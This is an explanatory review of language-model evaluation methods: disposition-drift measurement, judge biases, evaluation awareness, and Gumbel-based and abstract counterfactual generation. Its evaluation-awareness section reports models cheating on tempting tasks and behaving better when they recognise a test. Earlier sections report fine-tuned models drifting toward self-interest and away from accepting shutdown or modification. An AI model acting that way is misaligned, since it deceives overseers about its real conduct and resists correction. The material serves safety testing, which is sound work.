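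The list of features also has gaps, since only 61,521 of them had labels. Jiang, Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because Goodfire, the company that made the autoencoder, removed many of the harmful ones. Without those, the list is a poor choice for finding out whether a model has become dangerous. Response length is also a concern because a feature counts as present wherever it appears in the text, so a model that writes longer responses has more chances to show almost any feature.

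### Measuring traits chosen in advance

Safety testers often know which traits must not change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, scores responses on a few such traits and calls any change in them drift. One set of questions tests self-interest, that is, whether the model takes options that would expand its own resources or role. Another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a third tests whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two sets have 30 questions each, in six wordings. A Llama model sorts each answer into categories. The aligned rate is the percentage of answers in the acceptable category.

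Kaplan created drift on purpose to find out what the instrument can detect. He fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers while keeping the questions and the amount of training fixed. The comparison model was trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The table shows the change in the aligned rate for self-interest, in percentage points. Only Qwen3.5-9B has a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

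| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on until 90% of the answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights had already drifted by 30 points when 75% were harmful. In a separate run, also at 75%, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift from 21 points to 5. A comparison of responses therefore applies only to the settings used to generate them, and an operator who later turns off reasoning to save money may get quite different behavior.

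Kaplan reports the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time (2.8 standard errors). On self-interest, this is about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, because the model gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time and its answers vary little. For Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, it is 6.5 to 11 points. For harmful requests, which have only 35 questions, it is 11 to 23 points. Even the 3-point figure is somewhat optimistic, because readings of the unmodified Qwen differed by up to 3 points between servers, and the fine-tunes in the first row of the table ran on different servers from their comparison model.

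Many published results are far below this resolution. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% misalignment rate from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and the sample-size formula in the section on prompt changes gives the same answer. Repeated replies to one question aren't independent, so a test with eight questions can't reach that precision by asking each one 500 times.

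An overall score can hide drift that a test is precise enough to detect. In a preliminary run across seven traits, fully harmful training changed the overall aligned rate by −2.6 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4), which is not a clear change. But the aligned rate for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. Because the overall rate weights the seven traits equally, an 18-point fall in one trait lowers it by only 2.6 points.

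Choosing the trait that changed most again risks a chance finding. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for self-interest before the main experiments, and the fall shrank from 18 points to 12. The preliminary run had only about 25 prompts per trait, so it could also have missed smaller changes in other traits.

### Biases of model judges

VibeCheck, the autoencoder method and Kaplan's instrument all depend on a language model to judge responses. Some judges favor whichever response comes first. Suppose the two sets come from the same model, set A always comes first, and the judge picks the first response 60% of the time. A trait would then have a separability of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, four times VibeCheck's cutoff of 0.05, even though there is no real difference between the sets.

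Dunlap and colleagues correct for this by showing each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. If the two verdicts in the example are independent, the judge picks A both times in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs and B both times in another 24%. The bias cancels, but judging takes twice the computation and 52% of the pairs become ties.

Length is harder to correct because it is often a real difference between models. In the comparison of ChatGPT with human writers, three of VibeCheck's top ten traits were "longer", "more thorough" and "more comprehensive", which all match one remark by the annotators that ChatGPT's answers were longer and more detailed. An evaluator can count words directly, then ask the judge to compare other traits only between responses of similar length. Counting is also better for other surface features. VibeCheck's two judges agreed least on which response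 used more personal pronouns, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A count showed that "I", "we" and "you" appeared three times as often in Llama's responses.

Judges may also favor their own writing, a limitation that Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge. In their math comparison, which used only problems that GPT-4o and a Llama model had both solved correctly, GPT-4o won 76% of the comparisons but was also one of the two judges. Its explanations may have been better, since the Llama model tended to overexplain, but the comparison can't separate that from GPT-4o's possible bias toward its own writing. Kaplan avoids the most direct form of this problem for the Qwen models by using a judge from a different model family, though his judge for the Llama model is a larger Llama.

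Kaplan argues that a judge's biases matter less when the same judge scores a model before and after a change, because the biases cancel in the comparison. That holds only if the change doesn't affect the traits the judge is biased for or against. Suppose a judge gives an extra half point to answers longer than 300 words, and fine-tuning raises the share of such answers from 20% to 80%. The average score rises by 0.3 points even if nothing else about the answers has changed.

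Consistent labels don't rule out bias either, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. When Kaplan's judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise in the comparisons. Finding repeated mistakes takes labels from another source, and Kaplan's check was small. He labelled 20 replies himself, and an AI assistant labelled those and 40 more.

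### When a model recognizes the test

Even an unbiased judge sees only the responses a model gives during a test. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports on its pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

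A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that readings of the model's internal state in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little idea of the size or even the direction of the effect on behavior.

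It isn't obvious whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real-world situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and a correct description had the opposite effect from a false one. Kaplan's results also suggest that recognizing a test may have little effect by itself. His questions looked like test questions to both of his judges, but the ones that looked most like tests drifted no more or less than the others.

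Newer models may react more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. The result may also fit with Hsu and Arnesen's findings, since the added line gives some information about what the benchmark measures.

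A comparison of two models can mislead if one reacts to the test more than the other. The cheating rates of the two Fable models differ by 23 points without the extra line and by 46 points with it. An evaluator can check for this problem by adding such a line to both models' prompts and measuring how much each model's responses change. A small change is only weak evidence that a model isn't reacting to the test, because the line may not affect a model that had already recognized the test. Kaplan recommends drawing questions unpredictably from real use, which makes a test harder to recognize.

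## What would the model have written instead, if chance had stayed the same?

Comparing two sets of responses shows how a change affects a model's answers overall, but not how it would have affected a particular answer. In the earlier example, adding "Act as an accountant" to the question about the brother cuts the share of answers that recommend lending from 70% to 40%. Someone who got the answer "Sure, as long as you can spare it" can't tell from these percentages whether the accountant prompt would have changed it. Out of every 100 answers, 30 might switch from lending to refusing and none the other way, or 60 might switch to refusing while all 30 refusals switch to lending. The chance that an answer in favor of lending would have changed could therefore be anything from 43% to 86%.

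The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates three levels of causal question. The lowest is association, which covers patterns in observed data. In a log of chats, prompts that mention an accountant might get more refusals, but perhaps only because people with accountants ask about larger sums. The next is intervention, where an evaluator changes the prompt and samples new responses, which rules out that explanation. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns what an existing response would have been if the prompt had been changed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) write in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that research on language models often uses these terms loosely, especially "counterfactual".

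### Structural causal models

Answering a counterfactual question requires an assumption about how chance enters the process. A structural causal model makes this explicit by writing every variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

$$X_i=f_i(\text{causes of }X_i,\;U_i)$$

The noise terms contain all the randomness, so their values determine everything else. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the noise from what happened, make the change, and recompute the outcome with the same noise.

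Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, developed the version that researchers now use for language models, but their own example was medical. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a program to choose treatments. Standard estimates rated the program above the treatment the patients had received, although it was worse. Unlike an average over all patients, the counterfactuals identified specific records to check, those of the 10% of patients who had died but whom the program would supposedly have saved. In one record, the program would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because it had no glucose readings.

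In a language model, each token is a function of the next-token probabilities and some noise. The causal model has to specify the function that the sampler, the software that makes the random draw, uses to pick the token.

### The Gumbel-max rule

The usual choice is the Gumbel-max rule. For each token v in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1, turns it into noise from the Gumbel distribution, adds the noise to the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

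$$g_v=-\ln(-\ln u_v),\qquad y=\arg\max_v\,\big(\ln p_v+g_v\big)$$

This picks each token with exactly its probability p. The auditing method DiFR relies on the same kind of sampling. Because the noise is separate from the probabilities, we can change the probabilities and keep the noise. Suppose there are only three tokens, and an intervention changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Here is one possible draw.

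| Token | Noise | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | **−0.29** | −0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | −0.50 | **0.01** |
| C | 0.10 | −1.51 | −1.51 |

The sampler picked A, but with the same noise it would have picked B after the intervention.

With the noise fixed, another token can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. B's probability grew by a larger factor than any other token's, so if the sampler originally picked B, it would certainly pick B again.

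### Recovering the noise

Someone who controls the sampler can reuse the same random noise. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) store the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes a few integers instead of one noise value for every token in the vocabulary. Reusing only the initial seed wouldn't work, because an edited input can have a different number of tokens.

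If nobody kept the noise, one has to infer it from the text. The simplest way is to draw noise at random and discard every draw that wouldn't have produced the observed token. That is wasteful for a token with a probability of 1%, since it discards 99% of the draws. Ravfogel and colleagues use a direct method, which they call hindsight Gumbel sampling:

1. At each position in the text, draw the winning total from the standard Gumbel distribution.
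2. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the token's log-probability, allowing only values below the winning total.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total. What remains is noise that would have produced the observed text.
4. Apply the intervention and generate a new text with this noise. If the new text outlasts the original, draw fresh noise for the rest.

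The observed text narrows down the noise but doesn't determine it, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactuals with different probabilities.

### The three tokens worked out

With three tokens, we can calculate those probabilities exactly. The quantity −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. If we call it E, the noise is −ln E, and the token with the highest total is the one with the lowest E/p. We need one fact about such variables:

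$$P(E_B>a\,E_A\ \text{ and }\ E_C>b\,E_A)=\frac{1}{1+a+b}$$

Before the intervention, the sampler picks A if E_B is more than 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times E_A and E_C is more than 0.4 times E_A. Afterwards, the multiples are 5/3 and 2/3. These conditions are stricter, so whenever the sampler picks A afterwards, it also picked A before. The probability that it picks A both times is therefore 1/(1 + 5/3 + 2/3) = 0.3. Since the probability of A before the intervention was 0.5, a sampler that picked A then picks it again with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

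For C to win before the intervention, E_A must exceed 2.5 E_C and E_B must exceed 1.5 E_C. Afterwards, the multiples are 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B. To win both times, C must meet the larger multiple for each token, which happens with probability 1/(1 + 2.5 + 2.5) = 0.167. C's total probability afterwards is 0.2, which leaves 0.033 for cases where C replaces another token. That token must be A, because B never changes. An observed A therefore becomes C with probability 0.033/0.5 = 0.067 and B with probability 0.333. An observed C can't become A, because A's probability fell.

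| Observed token | Its probability | Becomes A | Becomes B | Becomes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Weighted average | | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For example, the average for B is 0.5 × 0.333 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.167 = 0.5. The averages match the new distribution because the intervention doesn't change how the noise is distributed. On a fresh draw, the probability of A would be 0.3 regardless of what the sampler had picked before.

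Reusing the same noise also makes comparisons less variable. In this example, the token changes in 23% of cases with shared noise and in 66% with a fresh draw, although the intervention shifted only 20 percentage points of probability. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares models this way, giving a small and a larger Llama model the same noise.

### Edited replies and a fictional census

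Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that says its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new random noise, it might thank the user for asking. If it reuses the original noise, it calls purple the color of lavender.

They tested this on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They replaced one random token in each reply and had the model rewrite everything after it, doing this once for a token in the first half and once for a token in the second. They measured the edit distance between the new and original endings, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, scaled for length. For both models, the new endings were closer to the original ones when the model reused the original noise than when it used fresh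 noise. This held even with nucleus sampling, which removes the guarantee of stability.

The result confirms that the method behaves as its design implies, since stability favors the original tokens, but it can't show that the counterfactuals are correct, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested for bias. They asked each model three times for census records of 50 fictional people. After dropping people with no income, they had 114 from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed a person's sex and regenerated the later entries with the same noise. In one version, everything after sex could change, including occupation. In the other, only income and the entries after it could change, which isolates the direct effect of sex on income.

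In both versions, most of Llama's men would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most of its women would have earned the same or more if they had been men. The effect was moderate, but comparing median incomes would have missed it, because the men and women in the records had the same median. This can happen if, for example, the women in the records are older. With Ministral, Asian Americans would have had less education if they had belonged to another race, while American Indians and Native Hawaiians would have had more.

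The average effects don't depend on the noise model, since an evaluator could change each person's sex, regenerate the record many times with fresh noise, and get the same average. But the statement about what most of the men would have earned does, because it matches each man with one particular alternative. The effective sample sizes are also smaller than the number of people, because each model wrote its people in three lists, and later entries in a list could depend on earlier ones.

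### Edits to the model itself

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. One of their interventions, MEMIT, adjusts some of a model's weights to change a single fact. They used it to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and, in a separate copy, koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. A precise edit should not change what the model writes about other subjects.

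To check, they had the original model continue the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens each. They inferred the noise behind each continuation and replayed it in the edited model. The edit distance between the two continuations was 10% to 15% for the two MEMIT edits, the smallest of any intervention they tried. The other interventions included two kinds of steering, which alters a model's internal numbers as it writes, and training to follow instructions.

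A distance of 10% to 15% can reflect large changes in a few texts while most stay the same. For each of the two edits, the paper prints five randomly chosen pairs of texts. Four pairs are identical, and the fifth is very different. In one text, the koala edit changed a species' range from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and northern Italy. Steering had stranger effects. An intervention meant to make biographies of men resemble those of women changed a professor of education into a microbiologist.

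The researchers also tested sentences about the Louvre itself. They collected 75 texts in which the original model mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, then generated a counterfactual for each. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the museum in Rome, and the other 45.4% still mentioned Paris.

This result doesn't show that the edited model gets the new location wrong 45% of the time, because the researchers kept only texts that mentioned Paris, and replaying the noise favors the original token. In the three-token example, an observed A stays A in 60% of replays, even though the changed model picks A in only 30% of fresh draws. Three of the 13 prompts also already contained the word "Paris", which no edit to the model could remove. Sampling the edited model afresh would better test whether the edit worked.

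Other details changed along with the city. In one original text, a Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and in its counterfactual, Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to associations in the model between a place and what usually follows it. Some of these changes are arguably what a good edit should produce, since a museum founded in medieval Rome would probably have had a different founder.

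### Noise behind a person's writing

Hindsight sampling works on any text, including text a person wrote. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use it in *Gumbel Machine* to show students how their own work could earn a higher grade. They recover the noise behind a student's summary, ask a model for a version with a different grade, and replay the noise at an adjustable strength.

At first, the noise guided the rewrites poorly because the model assigned low probability to the students' writing. Training the model on student work raised the similarity between the rewrites and the originals from 0.56 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 means identical, but the rewrites no longer reflected the requested grade. Further training on pairs of summaries with different grades corrected this. With this final model, replaying the noise raised similarity from 0.32 to 0.39 and hardly affected how well the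 rewrites matched the requested grade. On longer essays, similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.48, but agreement with the requested grade fell from 0.61 to 0.40.

This is a useful way to control similarity, but the rewrites aren't strictly counterfactuals. The best strength for the summaries was only a tenth of the original noise. Students also plan and revise, while the causal model assumes they write one token after another. The researchers describe the results as counterfactuals of a stand-in model, not of the student.

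### Other noise gives other counterfactuals

Many kinds of noise produce the same token probabilities but can give different counterfactuals. A common alternative to the Gumbel-max rule uses a single random number between 0 and 1 for each token it generates. The sampler lays the candidate tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where the number falls. The order of the tokens affects the counterfactuals but not the probabilities. The table shows the counterfactuals in the three-token example if the sampler originally picked A.

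| Sampling method | Stays A | Becomes B | Becomes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| Line in the order A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Line in the order A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fresh draw | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With the order A, C, B, an observed A often becomes C, whose probability didn't change, and never becomes B, whose probability rose. All four methods agree on the probabilities both before and after the intervention, so no amount of sampled text can show which method is right.

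Stability is the main argument for Gumbel noise. Oberst and Sontag give an example in which the line method replaces an outcome with one that the intervention made *less* likely, which seems perverse. But stability doesn't single out Gumbel noise, since both versions of the line method also satisfy it in the three-token example. Chatzi and colleagues accept that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. They also tried the line method on chat replies. Its counterfactuals were further from the originals than those with Gumbel noise, but closer than fresh draws.

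Ravfogel and colleagues' second defense comes from psychology. In 1927, Louis Thurstone modeled human choice by giving each option a fixed appeal plus independent random noise and assuming that people pick the option with the highest total. If a sampler works this way, with more than two tokens and the same noise distribution for each, only Gumbel noise gives a language model's probabilities. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the sampler follows Thurstone's model. Ravfogel and colleagues openly call that assumption an appeal to precedent, and a model of how people choose is weak evidence about how a computer program works.

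In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) rejects the premise that the noise should stay fixed. If the draw is truly random, the original response gives no information about what the draw would have been under a different prompt, so any fresh response to the new prompt is a valid counterfactual. This approach also works for commercial models whose samplers outsiders can't inspect. In the question about the brother, if each answer were a single token, reusing the same Gumbel noise would give a 43% chance that the accountant prompt changes an answer that favored lending, while a fresh draw would give 60%.

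Beckers also shows that Gumbel noise does more than enforce stability. In one example, the observed outcome becomes impossible and the two others get probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Stability allows either outcome, but Gumbel noise gives them counterfactual probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. He proposes instead a fresh draw that excludes only the outcomes stability forbids. But applied to the three tokens, his formula gives probabilities of 0.15, 0.69 and 0.16 instead of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the counterfactuals no longer match, on average, the model's probabilities after the intervention.

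Which version to use depends partly on the purpose. A user who likes most of a story and wants to change one detail needs a counterfactual close to the original. Someone looking for a small change in a prompt that would have reversed the advice needs outcomes that differ from the original, and Beckers points out that a bias towards closeness makes those harder to find. If a program used Gumbel noise and stored it, replaying the noise shows what that program would have written, but the answer depends on the sampler as well as the model.

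### After the first different token

Even with identical noise, two texts tend to diverge once one token differs, because every later probability depends on that token. If an intervention has a 1% chance of changing each token, about 22% of 25-token texts will contain a change, compared with about 99% of 500-token texts. The short continuations in the Wikipedia test therefore understate how much an intervention would alter a full-length response.

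An inserted word does more damage because the noise is tied to token positions. If the new text has one extra token, the noise that favored "gold" at position 50 now applies at a point in the text where "gold" may not fit. From then on, the shared noise no longer helps the text return to the original wording.

A story from Chatzi and colleagues shows how unpredictable the results can be. In the original, Captain Lyra finds a magical island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. When they renamed her Maeve and kept the same sampling noise, the text matched the original for more than two sentences, but she then reunited with a lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words. Replacing "sea" with "blue" led to another happy reunion. To learn whether the name Maeve makes happy endings more likely, an evaluator would need more than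 these single stories. They would have to generate many stories with each name and count the endings, which is an ordinary intervention.

An evaluator can avoid drift by keeping the original text as the context and checking, at each position, whether the changed model would still have picked the original token with the same noise. This shows where the intervention has a direct effect, but it doesn't produce a readable new text.

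### What edit distance misses

Edit distance, like BLEU, ignores meaning. Changing "I visited the Louvre in Paris" to "I visited the Louvre in Rome" replaces one word in six, a distance of 0.17. Changing it to "I went to see the Louvre in Paris" keeps the meaning but takes three edits in eight words, a distance of 0.38, more than twice as large.

So we can't tell from the 10% to 15% figure for the MEMIT edits how much of the shift was harmless. The koala edit relocated a species, which is clearly a change of fact, but a distance alone wouldn't distinguish it from a paraphrase. McNichols and colleagues compared a similarity score based on edit distance with teachers' ratings of how closely rewrites resembled the students' originals, and found a correlation of only 0.48. Labelling each pair as a rewording or a change of fact would make side effects easier to identify. *Abstract Counterfactuals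 for Language Model Agents* (2025) goes further and builds counterfactuals that preserve the meaning of the original response instead of its tokens.

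## What changes when the counterfactual keeps the meaning instead of the tokens?

Replaying the noise behind each token favors the original words, even if a word means something different after the change. Suppose an AI agent in a text adventure meets a bear and answers "2", the number of the option to hide. If the bear were a lion, option 2 would be to face the animal. The replayed noise would still favor "2", and therefore facing the lion, although the agent's original choice was cautious.

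*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) instead attaches the noise to an abstraction, a variable for the high-level meaning of a response in its context, such as "cautious" or "about a nurse". We can then ask what the agent would have done with the lion if the noise that led to its caution had stayed the same.

### From a response to its meaning and back

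The method adds a step at each end of the usual counterfactual procedure, to get from text to meaning and back:

1. Label the observed response with its abstraction y, such as "cautious".
2. Estimate how likely each abstraction was in the original situation s, which includes both the prompt and the model.
3. Infer the noise that would have produced y from those probabilities.
4. Change the prompt or the model, estimate the probability of each abstraction in the new situation s′, and apply the same noise. This gives the counterfactual abstraction y′.
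5. Draw a response a′ that has this abstraction from those the model might give in the new situation.

The last step uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(a'\mid y',s')=\frac{P(y'\mid a',s')\;P(a'\mid s')}{P(y'\mid s')}$$

The first factor in the numerator is the probability that the response has the abstraction y′, according to a classifier or a set of labels. The second is the model's probability of giving that response in the new situation. To apply the rule, an evaluator samples a batch of responses, labels each one, and gives more weight to those with the abstraction y′. The wording, names and length of the new text are all sampled anew.

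In the question about the brother, if the Gumbel noise is put on "lend" or "refuse", an answer that advised lending has a 57% chance of still advising it under the accountant prompt, the same as when each answer was a single token. With an abstraction, the calculation works for answers of any length.

Pona and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of computation that sampling requires. Sampling needs the largest batches when the meaning is rare. Each combination of model, dataset and type of abstraction took about four hours to run on a server with one graphics card.

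### The bear and the lion

Here is the example with made-up probabilities.

| Option | With the bear | Probability | With the lion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face it | 0.4 | Hide | 0.2 |
| 2 | Hide | 0.4 | Face it | 0.5 |
| 3 | Run | 0.2 | Run | 0.3 |

When the counterfactual keeps the token noise, the Gumbel-max rule picks option 2 if each other option's random number exceeds a certain multiple of option 2's. For options 1 and 3, those multiples are 1 and 0.5 with the bear, and 0.4 and 0.6 with the lion. For option 2 to be picked both times, each number must exceed the larger of its two multiples, 1 for option 1 and 0.6 for option 3, which happens with probability 1/(1 + 1 + 0.6) = 0.385. Dividing by 0.4, the probability of option 2 with the bear, gives 0.96, so an agent that hid from the bear would almost certainly face the lion.

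The noise can instead be put on the choice between "cautious" and "brave", with hiding and running both counted as cautious. Caution has a probability of 0.6 with the bear and 0.5 with the lion. The multiple for bravery is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 with the bear and 1 with the lion, so the agent is cautious both times with probability 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Dividing by 0.6 gives a 0.83 chance that an agent who was cautious with the bear would also be cautious with the lion.

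The final step splits this 0.83 between hiding and running in proportion to their probabilities with the lion. Hiding gets 0.83 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.33, running gets 0.5, and facing the lion gets the remaining 0.17.

As with tokens, other kinds of noise fit the same probabilities, and under them the chance of facing the lion can be anywhere from 17% to 83%. Counterfactual stability determines the answer, 17%, when the abstraction has only two values, but it usually doesn't determine the answer when there are more. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which shares two authors with the abstract method's paper, therefore bounds the answer instead of assuming one kind of noise. It notes that without further assumptions such bounds are often too wide to be useful.

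Pona and colleagues tried the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of choose-your-own-adventure games whose scenes have labels such as killing, deception and stealing. OLMo-1B, a small open model, played the games. In one scene it picked option 0, which led to physical harm. In the altered scene, the abstract method raised the probability of the options that led to physical harm, while replaying the token noise raised the probability of option 0 regardless of what it now led to.

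The altered scene also had a new option 3, which had no noise to replay from the first scene, so the researchers set its noise to zero. This slightly handicaps the new option, because Gumbel noise is above zero 63% of the time. Drawing fresh noise would have been fairer, and the hindsight method already does this for text that runs longer than the original. The paper presents four such cases as illustrations and gives no success rate for the games, so the cases show how the two methods differ but not how often the difference matters.

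### Why the averages match the changed model

Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, give each response exactly the probability it has in the new situation. Given noise u, the method draws an abstraction and then a response with that abstraction. The average over u is therefore

$$\sum_{u}P(u)\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid u,s')\,P(a'\mid y',s')=\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid s')\,P(a'\mid y',s')=P(a'\mid s')$$

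The first step works because averaging over the noise gives each abstraction its ordinary probability in the new situation. The second step adds up the ways of reaching the same response.

The numbers for the lion confirm this. An agent that was brave with the bear is certain to be brave with the lion, because bravery became more likely. Agents are cautious with the bear 60% of the time, so the overall chance of facing the lion is 0.6 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.5, as in the table. The chance of hiding is 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.2, and the chance of running is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

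A simpler method would sample responses to the lion and throw away any that don't match the original abstraction. It would fail this test because every agent that was cautious with the bear would also be cautious with the lion. The overall rate of caution would stay at 60% instead of falling to 50%, hiding the lion's effect. The noise lets an abstraction change when the intervention makes it less likely.

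The proof in the paper's appendix uses a general noise distribution, so it gives no reason to prefer Gumbel noise to any other kind that produces the right probabilities. It also holds for a useless classifier. If the labels were coin flips, every response would get the same weight and the method would return fresh draws, which also have the right average. The proof therefore verifies the arithmetic but doesn't show that the abstraction captures what it is supposed to.

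### Where the abstraction comes from

A supervised abstraction comes from a classifier trained on labelled text. Pona and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognize 28 professions in biographies and 27 emotions plus "neutral" in Reddit comments. The F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right, was 0.85 out of 1 for professions but only 0.63 for emotions.

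An unsupervised abstraction needs no labelled data. The researchers sample continuations from before and after the intervention, pool them, and prompt GPT-4o mini to divide the pool into topics. The same model then assigns each text to a topic, and its token probabilities for the topic numbers show how certain the assignment is. The researchers did not use the entailment test from semantic entropy because it works better for answers that make a specific claim than for free text. With their method, they don't have to choose a property in advance, but GPT-4o mini determines how broad the topics are.

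That breadth can change the answer. This table shows what an agent that hid from the bear would have done if it had faced the lion instead, under different abstractions. Every case uses Gumbel noise.

| What the replayed noise determines | Hide | Face it | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh draw) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Cautious or brave | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Face, hide or run | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
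| Stay or run | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| The option's number | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

"Stay or run" reasonably describes the agent's behavior, but it groups hiding with facing the animal, and the chance of facing the lion rises from 17% to over 60%. The token method is a special case, shown in the last row, where the abstraction is the token itself. An evaluator can't choose an abstraction from the model's probabilities, because every row is consistent with them. The choice has to depend on the question the evaluator wants to answer. Someone who wants to know whether the agent's caution would have lasted should choose "cautious or brave" before seeing the results.

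### Biographies and Reddit comments

In their main experiment, Pona and colleagues repeated Ravfogel and colleagues' steering of GPT-2 XL from biographies of men towards biographies of women. This steering had sometimes changed the person's job as well. They took the first eight tokens of 250 biographies, had the original model continue them, and used both methods to generate counterfactual continuations for the steered model.

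The second experiment changes the prompt, a Reddit comment, by replacing its last token with the model's most likely alternative. It then compares the emotion or topic of the continuations. The models were GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, both very small by current standards.

The paper uses three measures:

- The change rate is the share of cases in which the most probable abstraction among the counterfactuals differs from the original one. Lower is better.
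- The increase rate is the share of cases in which the original abstraction is more probable among the counterfactuals than among fresh draws from the changed model. Higher is better.
- Semantic tightness is the average cosine similarity between counterfactuals of the same original, using the mpnet encoder. The table shows how often the abstract method's counterfactuals were tighter.

| Task and abstraction | Change rate, abstract | Change rate, token | Increase rate, abstract | Increase rate, token | Abstract is tighter |
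|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, profession | 4% | 40% | 98% | 59% | 78% |
| Biographies, topics | 12% | 38% | 98% | 73% | 81% |
| Comments, emotion (GPT-2 XL) | 2% | 32% | 96% | 68% | 76% |
| Comments, emotion (Llama) | 5% | 37% | 97% | 67% | 72% |
| Comments, topics (GPT-2 XL) | 27% | 54% | 87% | 48% | 82% |
| Comments, topics (Llama) | 41% | 67% | 75% | 47% | 80% |

The abstract method does better on every measure in every row. The paper also checks whether keeping the profession undoes the steering, for instance by turning the women back into men. This seems to happen rarely, because the mix of pronouns was similar with both methods. One would expect a similar mix from the proof, since both methods have to reproduce the steered model's output on average.

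### How much of the advantage is built in

The first two measures score the same abstraction that the method was designed to carry over, so much of its lead is guaranteed. With Gumbel noise on the abstraction, the probability that a value is selected both before and after the intervention is never lower than the product of its two separate probabilities. A counterfactual is therefore at least as likely as a fresh draw to keep the original abstraction (0.83 versus 0.5 for the cautious agent). With exact calculations and certain labels, the increase rate should be close to 100%, so the 98% for biographies is a sign that the software works. The 75% in the last row suggests that sampling error or uncertain labels affected many cases.

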